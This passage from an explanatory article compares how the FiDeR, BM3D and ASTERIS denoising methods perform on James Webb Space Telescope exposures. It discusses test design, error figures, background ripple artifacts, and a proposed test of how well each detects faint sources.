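Wang's team also used nine real exposures from Webb's near-infrared camera, denoising each one separately and comparing it with the average of the other eight. This is a cleaner design than the 168-exposure comparison for ASTERIS, because the exposure being tested isn't part of the reference. The reference is also noisy, so even a perfect denoiser would show an error about a third as large as the raw exposure's. Within 6 pixels of the source's centre, the error was 35.4 counts in the raw exposures, 35.3 with BM3D and 16.6 with FiDeR, compared with about 12 for a perfect denoiser. Farther out, BM3D did slightly better than FiDeR, with an error of 5.6 counts against 5.7.

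A test on three MIRI exposures showed benefits mainly close to a star and in the star's measured brightness. The reference in this test included the exposure being tested.

None of this shows whether FiDeR can find fainter sources than ASTERIS, because Wang's team did not compare the two or measure completeness and purity. By a rough estimate, even the faintest simulated stars had a signal-to-noise ratio of nearly 40, far above the usual detection limit of 5. FiDeR also leaves smooth, faint ripples in the background. These do little harm next to a bright star, but near the detection limit a ripple about as wide as the telescope's blur could be mistaken for a source. Wang's team warns that error bars on the denoised images must allow for this leftover correlated noise, and the same caution applies to ASTERIS.

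The nine Webb exposures would be good data for comparing the two programs. They show a galaxy cluster, SMACS J0723, that was not a target of any of the five observing programmes Guo's team used. An astronomer could add artificial sources near the detection limit, give eight of the exposures to ASTERIS and the ordinary stack of the same eight to FiDeR, and set the detection thresholds so that both have the same purity. The program that found more of the artificial sources would be better at detection.
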